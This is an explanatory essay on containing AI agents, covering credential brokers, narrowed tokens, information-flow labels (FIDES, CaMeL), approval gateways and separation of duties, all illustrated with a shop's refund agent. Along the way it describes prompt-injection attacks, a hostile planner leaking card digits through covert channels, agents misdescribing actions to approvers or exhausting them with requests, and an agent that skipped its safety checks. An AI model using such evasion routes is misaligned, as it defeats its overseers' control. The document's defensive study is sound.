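Shortening the key's life from 90 days to an hour removes nearly all the exposure. Cutting it further to a minute gains nothing, because software can do a day's damage in half a minute. To get the exposure down to £50, the shop also has to limit what the credential can do. The £1.35 million figure is also based on nobody noticing for three months, which is pessimistic, although a thief who took a few hundred pounds a day might well go unnoticed that long.

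The £50 figure applies only to theft. If the agent itself misbehaves, it can request one handle after another, and the broker may issue them all, so the daily loss could again reach £15,000.

### Making a token narrower

A broker needs a way to turn a broad credential into a narrow one. One common method is to request the narrow one from the server that issues credentials. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a standard procedure for this. A program sends the issuing server a token it already has, and can also name the service it intends to call and the permissions it needs there. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token. In the paper's worked example, a website's front end exchanges a user's token for one that works only at a particular back-end service and lasts a minute.

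The new token can represent the user through impersonation, where the receiving service sees only the user, or through delegation, where the token can name both the user and the program acting for them. Delegation suits agents better, because with impersonation the shop's records would attribute the agent's refunds to a member of staff.

The standard permits narrowing but does not require it, since the fields for target and permissions are optional. A request can also cover more than its author meant. Asking for "read" and "write" at both the order database and the payments service yields all four combinations, including the right to change order records, which the shop has forbidden. The exchange does not link the two tokens, so cancelling the original does not necessarily cancel the new one. Because the new token in the example is still a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use, the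 broker should make the exchange outside the sandbox and keep the new token there.

Chains of agents create further problems for the standard. Existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body. There are also no common rules for checking a path of delegation across several token exchanges, according to another draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

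Macaroons make a token narrower without going back to the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, most of them at Google, designed a token to which any holder can add conditions but from which nobody can remove them. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Let K be a secret that only the payments service knows. A macaroon for one refund could then have this chain of codes:

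- σ₀ = HMAC(K, a random number)
- σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "order = 7730")
- σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "amount ≤ £50")
- σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, "time ≤ 14:05")

The holder receives the random number, the three conditions and the last code, σ₃. To add a condition, it uses σ₃ as the key for the next code. To remove the time limit, it would need σ₂, which it cannot recover from σ₃. When the macaroon comes back, the payments service starts from K, recomputes the chain, compares the result with the code it received and checks that each condition holds. A condition can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that a fraud check has approved the request.

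Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons have no real advantage over earlier schemes of this kind except speed and ease of adoption, and that only the target service can verify one. Macaroons are also still bearer tokens. Their codes verify just as well the second time, so the payments service must remember which macaroons it has accepted if each is to be used only once. Most importantly, the broker must add the conditions before the agent receives anything, because if the agent holds the broad version and is instructed to narrow it, the guarantee again depends on the agent behaving well.

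The rule that authority can shrink but never grow is also useful when one agent hands work to another. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that expresses this rule as comparisons between the parent's token and the child's. The action and the resource must stay the same. The child's token cannot permit more uses than the parent's (b′ ≤ b) or expire later (e′ ≤ e), and it must allow fewer further hand-overs (d′ < d), so the chain must eventually end. These comparisons do not relate one child to another, so the checking software also has to count all uses against the original token. Otherwise, three workers could each make a refund on a token that permits only one refund.

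### Two prototypes and their results

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. For web requests, the broker checks the method, host and path, requires the body to match a declared format and then adds the key itself. For commands over SSH, the usual protocol for controlling another computer, the broker runs the command, and the agent never gets a connection it could redirect. The design's security depends on the broker, its policy engine, its secret store and the operating system's separation between processes. An attacker with administrator rights on the machine is out of scope.

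When prompted to reveal a web key, the agent did so in every trial with the two comparison systems, which gave it the key directly, and in no trial with CapSeal. An agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation works. In the other security tests, no system leaked an SSH key or used a credential outside its permitted scope, even the two without a broker. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that CapSeal's checks prevent misuse, although the design gives reasons to expect that they would. CapSeal added only 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command.

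AgentCap comes closer to testing for misuse. Its policy engine approves or rejects every tool call the model proposes. For each approved call, it issues a signed token limited to that agent, session, action and resource, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The policy can also reject a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted text.

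Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it with two older OpenAI models on two benchmarks of injected instructions, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The last column shows the drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
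| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The zeros are weaker evidence of security than they seem. Both models faced the same checks, and some attacks on GPT-4o got through. Those attacks either needed only a written reply, with no tool call, or exploited details the policy didn't protect. An adversary who chose GPT-5.4's outputs could have used the same gaps, so its zero is partly due to the model's own behaviour. Each figure also comes from a single run.

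Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the main drawbacks are the lost tasks and the work of writing a policy. The researchers wrote theirs by hand from the tool and task descriptions. In a rival system, Progent, the model generates the policy at run time. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.35 per cent for AgentCap. Leaving the policy to the model also fails the substitution test, because the adversary would then write the rules. Handwritten policies can contain errors too, and AgentCap includes a program that looks for them before deployment. In one customer-service policy, it found two conflicting rules that would have prevented any agent from getting permission to delete a customer.

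### What a broker leaves open

A broker protects only the credentials it manages. Other secrets can reach the agent as ordinary data, such as when a command returns a database password or a repository contains a forgotten key. Microsoft's agent once picked up a customer's credential this way, and the company is now piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before they reach the model. The filter can misjudge what is a secret, whereas the proxy's checks on a handle don't depend on that kind of judgement.

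The PocketOS key was a secret of this kind. Even with a broker installed, the agent could have found the same key if Crane's company had left the old file where the agent could read it. As a second defence, CapSeal rejects requests in which the agent supplies its own authorisation. If every route out of the sandbox applied that rule, a key found in a file would be useless. The rule would also address the attack on Claude Cowork, which relied on the attacker's own key.

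The broker is also an attractive target, since it holds all the credentials that the agents lack. A proxy that checks a path inside an encrypted request has to decrypt the request, so it sees the data as well. The broker is also a deputy in Hardy's sense, acting for many callers with authority that none of them has, so a mistake in matching handles to credentials could give one caller another's access. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the secret-handling code into a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The shop can limit the damage more simply by giving its broker a key that allows refunds but not changes to the caps. An attacker who took over the broker could then ignore every check on handles but would still be limited by the daily cap.

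Finally, an agent can do harm with a valid handle. A fixed set of tools limits the kinds of action available, but an agent can still restart the wrong server with a tool for restarting servers. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's newer connection for agents offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that conclusion is too strong. The refund agent's handles would name the right order, expire on time and work only once, but the agent could still use them to refund customers who were owed nothing.

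## Limiting what untrusted text can make the agent do

The refund agent has to read messages from strangers, and instructions in those messages could persuade it to misuse even a valid handle. Filters that look for such instructions are too unreliable to be the main defence, as the replies to NIST about adaptive attacks pointed out. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), by Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a competition in which 500 participants beat all 12 of the published defences they faced. The defences were meant to stop injection and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training), and the original papers on most of them had reported almost no successful attacks. It is safer to assume that some injections will work and to limit what they can achieve.

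### Rules against risky combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, but that is difficult because an agent can send data out just by loading an image from an attacker's web address or giving the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply all three. For example, one GitHub connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

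The trifecta covers only stolen data. An agent that pays refunds nobody is owed loses money without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that can read mail from anyone, access private data and send messages. Its designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three abilities without these limits should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

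Willison welcomed the rule but later wrote in a forum post, as simonw, that it leaves a gap because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

The refund agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, has access to order records and pays out money. Under the Rule of Two, a person would have to supervise all 400 requests a day, which would take more than 13 hours of staff time at two minutes each. The rule requires this much supervision because it treats the whole agent as suspect once it has read anything untrusted. A more precise method tracks which values the untrusted text could have influenced.

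### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and combines the labels whenever a program combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent system built at Microsoft that uses this method. In FIDES, integrity labels record whether data is trusted, and confidentiality labels record who may read it.

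The combined label is at least as strict as each of the originals. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. For integrity, anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a language model's input influenced which words in its output. FIDES therefore gives each output the combined label of everything the model was shown. If the refund agent reads a customer's message, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, even an amount it copied correctly from the order database.

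FIDES checks labels just before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the call and its inputs are trusted. Another lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference. Let V(s, m) be everything an attacker sees when the secret data is s and the attacker's message is m. Noninterference requires that V(s₁, m) = V(s₂, m) for every message m and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, so that the attacker learns nothing about the secret. The integrity version requires that the agent's protected actions not depend on m. A refund agent that met this standard could not let a customer's request affect whether it paid a refund.

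Useful agents need deliberate exceptions to label-based restrictions. A declassification rule releases particular information despite its label, and an endorsement rule lets untrusted data be treated as trusted. FIDES can base these exceptions on how much information an answer can carry. For example, an isolated model might read a message and answer only yes or no. Software restricts its output to those two words, so injected text can at most flip the answer. A policy might allow an action based on that one bit but not on free text from the same message.

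Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It stops the agent from copying secrets to places where they don't belong, but an observer may still infer something about those secrets from which actions the agent takes.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It combines labels with Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office worker who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

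1. The planning model receives the request but not the calendar. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads today's entries, has a model format them and emails the result to John Doe.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the calendar and labels the entries with their source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter passes the entries to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
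4. The interpreter stores the answer in a labelled variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never sees what is in it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, which is itself a short Python function. The policy might check that the address did not come from the calendar and that John Doe may read everything in the message.
6. If the check passes, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it refuses.

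An injection in a calendar entry can't add a tool call, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the calendar. But the injection can still change what the quarantined model writes, so John Doe might receive a schedule that omits a meeting, or a request to approve a payment.

An honest planning model can also write a program that lets untrusted text control the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction from the file and called the matching tool. Because the policy checks were off, the attacker's text in the file could direct the agent.

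FIDES applies the same ideas to an agent that plans as it goes. It hides a field from the planning model only if showing that field would make the model's context less trusted. The model can still pass the hidden field to a tool, so it might send an untrusted summary to a recipient whose address must be trusted. When the next step depends on hidden text, the planning model can send the quarantined model a limited question, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting.

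### Six patterns for simpler agents

Many agents don't need an interpreter and a full set of labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
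|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
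| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and a model with tools handles the results by name | Corrupt those results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

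One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. The customer may be the attacker, so they suggest tying such actions to the customer's login, as the refund agent's harness does. They also consider a classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but an attacker could put a furniture question and a malicious request in the same message. An action selector is safer because it can choose only from a list of actions the shop is willing to carry out, but it rejects reasonable requests that the list doesn't cover.

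### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test AgentCap, simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment and used injections that named the agent's tools. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the last column averages the four environments.

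| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent | On | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues report that, under those checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, the advantage under policy checks grew to 16 points, and with the checks off FIDES trailed the ordinary agent by only 6.3 points. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less. FIDES also makes extra calls to the quarantined model, which add delay and use more tokens.

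The zeros partly reflect how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the policies will not block an injection in that field.

Assessments of CaMeL differ on how much it reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, describes it as substantially more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a larger loss. In its tests with MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with policy checks off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks collapsed. The planning model and the strictness of the policies both affect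 the result, which may explain the difference. RANDORI, a newer system in the same tests, was nearly perfectly secure and completed about as many tasks as the baseline.

A recurring failure in these systems arises when the task requires untrusted text to influence what the agent does. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document that an attacker wrote. Labels cannot separate the attack from the task, because the user asked the agent to follow the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a general limit of information-flow defences. A refund request has the same structure, because the shop wants the customer's message to affect whether it pays.

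### Separate authority for each part of an action

A customer's message may be good evidence of why a refund is due without being a good source for the amount. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls it authority laundering when text that should count only as evidence ends up choosing or approving an action. The proposed system, CXI, leaves the model free to suggest anything but makes three checks before a tool runs:

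- Each protected field, such as a recipient or file path, must have a value from a source with authority over that field.
- If the tool will interpret the content, as it would a database command or a change to a program, trusted code must have authorised its exact effect.
- The call itself needs a permission that works only once, so untrusted text can't trigger a repeat.

All three must refer to the same proposed action, so an attacker can't reuse an authorisation for a different one. Exceptions are equally narrow. For example, a file path found in an error log may fill the file-path field once trusted code has checked it, but the word "approved" in the same log can't fill the approval field.

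A tool call can have the right format and still be unauthorised. In 192 test cases, a system that checked only the format carried out the unauthorised action every time, while CXI never did. In 400 tasks for coding agents, CXI allowed no unauthorised actions, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks (58 per cent). Another 73 tasks failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, and 61 failed because the proposed effect lacked authorisation. In the other 35, the agent's actions were authorised but didn't solve the task.

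On AgentDojo, Santos-Grueiro ran 720 episodes under six defence settings. Agents safely completed 199, and none of the 204 actions that CXI admitted was unauthorised. The 199 covers all six settings, so it doesn't show how many tasks agents fail because of CXI. One part of the check, for models that the operator runs directly, takes about 0.16 milliseconds per case. With commercial models, which need several calls, requests in the AgentDojo tests took 9 to 15 seconds.

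Writing the policies takes a lot of work. The test policies covered 149 fields across 24 tools and other endpoints, and the first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The policies treated some fields as plain data even though those fields could change what a tool did.

### What the proofs cover

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard less strict than noninterference that needs no list of exceptions. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it never lets an attacker tell apart two secrets that the imaginary agent would keep indistinguishable. For example, an assistant whose job is to send its owner's calendar to anyone requesting a meeting may send it even when an injection prompts it to, but may not add a password-reset code,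 because no genuine request would have produced one.

The standard can allow too much leakage. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN and replies only "right" or "wrong". An injection that reveals the whole PIN still meets the standard, because for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version in which the guess can't depend on the secret.

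Dongol's computer-checked proofs include a rule that works for every plan. At the first untrusted read, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Injected calls then reveal nothing that the plan itself would not. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model's timing doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can't see when each step happens. If the system withdraws the tools later, an injected call can succeed in the meantime.

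The refund agent could not work under that rule, since opening a customer's message would remove its power to pay. But a related result about loops allows a system to restore the tools for the next message if it first starts a fresh session and clears everything the model retained from the last one. If the old message stays in the context, it can still cause a leak. The shop should therefore handle each of its 400 daily requests in a separate session.

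These proofs are only about leaks. An injection that causes a wrongful payment without revealing anything is outside their scope.

### If the planning model is hostile

CaMeL and FIDES protect a well-behaved planning model from third parties. Costa and colleagues include the model in their trusted base, and Dongol assumes a trusted planner. Neither assumption passes the substitution test. An adversary who controls the planning model can write its own goal into the program without injecting anything. The model's text also starts with a trusted label, because the label records only that the model has seen nothing untrusted.

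Some policies still constrain such a planner. The table applies five rules to a refund agent with a planning model, assuming that the interpreter, the order database and the payments service work.

| Rule | Against injected text in a customer's message | Against a hostile planning model |
|---|---|---|
| The refund amount and card number have trusted labels | Holds | Fails, because the model can invent values that count as trusted |
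| The amount and card match the order record | Holds | Holds |
| No message contains another customer's data | Holds for copied data | Holds for copied data, but the model can encode the data in its choice of messages |
| Unattended refunds stay within £15,000 a day | Holds | Holds |
| The shop pays only refunds it owes | Fails if the message misleads the agent | Fails |

A rule holds when the interpreter or the payments service can check the action against a record that the model cannot change. The rule about labels fails because it relies on whatever the planning model writes.

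The rule about other customers' data holds only in part, because a program can branch on a secret. In Dongol's example, the program sends a harmless 1 or 0 depending on a private value, and every message passes the label check. The last four digits of a card number have 10,000 possible values, so 14 such messages would be enough to reveal them (2¹⁴ = 16,384). CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, is meant to close this route, but other covert channels, such as message timing, may remain.

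### Rebuilding the refund agent

CaMeL plans from the user's request because it trusts the user. The refund agent's users are customers, so a planner that worked from their messages would take instructions from a possible attacker. The plan has to come from the shop. Since every refund follows much the same course, an engineer can write the program once, and the shop needs no planning model at all. A request would then go as follows:

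1. The harness starts a fresh session and identifies the customer's order from their login.
2. A model without tools reads the message. Software restricts its answer to one item on the order and one of five reasons: not delivered, damaged, wrong item, unwanted or other.
3. Ordinary code gets the item's price, delivery record and any earlier refund from the order database.
4. The code applies the shop's rules. For example, it might refund an unwanted item only after the warehouse has scanned the return. It sends every request marked "other" to staff.
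5. If a refund is due, the code gives the payments service the order and item numbers. The request has no field for an amount or a card. The service looks up both in the order record and applies its usual limits.
6. The code fills in a standard reply that contains no text from the message.

The amount and card now come from the order database, whatever the customer writes. This also protects against false figures that contain no instruction, which a filter for injected instructions would miss. For example, a customer might write "I paid £49.99" for an item that cost £19.99. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes false values for financial parameters as a separate kind of attack from prompt injection.

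For an order of three items, the model can give only 15 different answers. At worst, a message can obtain an undeserved refund for the most expensive item on the customer's own order. Suppose a £12 scarf arrived damaged along with an undamaged £45 coat. A customer who gets the model to choose the coat gains £33, but could have gained the same amount by lying about which item was damaged, so injection no longer has any advantage over an ordinary lie. The same limit applies if an adversary replaces the model, but the adversary can also give false answers for honest customers, so the total loss could again reach the daily cap.

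The new design is less flexible. A customer's request to keep a scratched table for half its price doesn't fit any of the first four reasons, so it goes to staff. If one request in ten were like this, staff would handle 40 a day.

The shop must also check which parts of its database it can trust. Dongol notes that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. An order record may contain delivery notes or a gift message written by the customer. The code can safely use the price and card fields, but it should treat the customer's text as untrusted. Messages that the shop forwards to staff are also untrusted, so if another agent later summarises them, that agent needs its own limits.

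## Getting approval through a separate channel

The payments service holds any refund above £50 until a member of staff approves it. The simplest method would be for the refund agent to message a staff member, ask "OK to refund £85 on order 8114?" and pass the answer to the service. This would give almost no protection if an adversary controlled the agent. The agent could describe a different refund from the one it had requested, report an approval that nobody gave, or get a real approval and then change the amount.

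*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. An adversary who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The first condition requires an out-of-band channel, a path the agent can neither read from nor write to.

### Where approvals go wrong

Approval typed into the agent's own chat is weak because anyone who can write there can give it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

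If an approval request goes to a colleague's phone, the agent can't answer it. But if the agent still writes the request, the colleague may be approving a false description. In one test, 15 language models stood in for the approver. A user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had also blind-copied another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused when they saw the actual recipients.

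A false description can also come from the web page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) points out that a browser agent may describe an action using a button's label, which the page's author chose. For example, the agent may describe a click as "Save draft" when the button submits a bank transfer.

Even an accurate description gives little protection if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms for this weakness, and in four the action could change between approval and execution. In five, an approved action ran again if someone restored the program to an earlier state.

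### An approved refund, step by step

To fix these weaknesses, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that stores each request, describes it to the approver and carries it out. If the shop's payments service worked in the same way, the £85 refund would go as follows:

1. The agent requests the refund. The service looks up the price and the card, stores the complete request and gives the agent only a reference number.
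2. The service computes a digest of the stored request. This is a short code that changes if any byte of the request changes.
3. The service builds a description from the stored request, with the item, the amount, the last digits of the card and any earlier refunds on the order.
4. A member of staff opens the description on their phone. It comes directly from the service, so the agent has no chance to alter it.
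5. If they approve, the phone signs the digest and the reference number with a key stored on the phone. The service can check the signature but can't produce one.
6. The service marks the approval as used and pays the refund it stored in step 1. If the agent has meanwhile sent a different amount, the digests don't match and the service refuses.
7. If nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, the request expires and counts as refused.

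Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to prove that their gateway executes only what the person approved. The proof rests on three assumptions, and when they dropped any one, the program found an attack. The first is that the approver decides from the trusted description and ignores the agent's explanation. The second is that only the right person can register a phone, because otherwise the agent could register its own key and approve its own requests. The third is that the approval page accurately shows what the digest stands for, because the phone signs the digest without displaying that information.

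### The precedent in European payments

European banks have worked under a similar rule for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a customer authorises an online payment. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, which works only once. If a customer approves a £200 payment to a plumber and malicious software then redirects it to a thief, the code no longer matches the payment.

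The regulation also requires the bank to protect the information on the payer's screen. If one phone handles both the payment and the approval, the bank must limit the damage from a compromised phone, for example by running the two in separate secure environments. A customer can approve several payments together, but the code must match the total and the named payees. The shop could let staff approve refunds in batches on the same terms.

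Amount and payee describe a payment almost completely, but many agent actions have more parts. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, 20 per cent of attacks got through when the description contained only those two fields, compared with 6 per cent when it was complete. The attacks that got through with the two-field description included changes to an email's text.

Programs are even harder to describe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. So the approval has to cover the script's contents as well as the command, and the approver has to be able to judge the contents.

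### Does a better description help?

Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, with the agent lying about what it was doing. Attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the description shown to the approver, and 3 per cent when the gateway wrote it. The approver was a program that compared the description with the task more carefully than any person would. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. The gateway's description made no difference to this approver until the researchers removed the agent's explanation, which cut the attack success rate from 54 to 5 per cent. The shop should therefore leave the agent's explanation off the approval screen.

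The separate phone made no measurable difference. A trusted description on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. This is unsurprising, since the attacker could not control that computer's display in any experiment. A phone is worth having where an agent might gain control of the display, for example if it operates the browser in which staff approve refunds.

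Irshad and colleagues instead put the description in the browser's own interface, which a web page cannot alter. Their system refuses by default and rereads the recipient and amount as the request leaves the browser. Across 24 scenarios, it cut the attack success rate to zero from a baseline of 68–100 per cent, depending on the model. Agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks. A program played the approver in this study too, so both studies measure what an attentive person could catch.

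### Separation of duties

Businesses have long divided sensitive work so that nobody can both propose and approve it. One employee orders stock, another records its arrival and a third authorises payment, so it takes more than one dishonest person to pay for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) made this principle part of a formal model of computer security. In their model, users can change important data only through certified programs, and the person who certifies a program may not run it. In the shop, the agent proposes larger refunds, a member of staff approves them and the payments service pays them.

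*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this division on agents that can run commands and change files on a Windows computer. A planner proposes each action. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the records.

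The planner can submit an action as a form with a named operation and exact file paths, which the gate can check without interpreting a command. An approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, and it works once. Jing added both properties after tests broke earlier versions. In one version, an agent could get approval for a file, then replace it and run the replacement. In another, an agent could reuse an approval.

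The benchmark has 313 cases. The table shows how often disguised attacks succeeded and how often the system blocked ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

In the attack figures, every request for human approval counts as approved, as if the agent could answer it, so the figures show how the system performs without a careful person's help. The sandbox accounts for the final drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, and for all the blocked tasks. Checking the file's bytes just before running it did nothing against disguised commands, but with this check the system blocked 90.3 per cent of tampering after approval, up from 61.3 per cent.

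The 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed, so the close match between the two rates is partly luck. All the tests used a single computer.

For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and had them judge 150 cases five times each. When requests for confirmation were again counted as approved, the models permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. All five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The policy gate is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same case. A single good test result is therefore much weaker evidence that a model will reliably decide when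 approval is needed than that a gate will.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many routine actions stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

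An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

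Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but those who relied on ordinary prompts still approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a reason to give the agent wider permissions.

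A hostile agent could tire its approver on purpose. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten, and each decision is independent. An agent that asks 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9^20). If the service locks it out after three refusals, the chance falls to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9^3). Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven packages where they could test for one. Their own gateway has several limits, but flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

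### Choosing what to send to a person

Microsoft currently lets its cloud-repair agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. These rules depend only on the type of operation, so software can apply them without trusting the model, although an agent can still leak what it reads.

Microsoft considers the rule safe but crude, because it treats restarting a spare test machine like restarting one that customers depend on. Its engineers are building a guard, separate from the agent, that will judge the operation, its target and the evidence for it together. Low-risk actions with current evidence will go ahead, and the rest will wait for a person. The engineers added the evidence requirement after their agent shut down a virtual machine without completing its safety checks.

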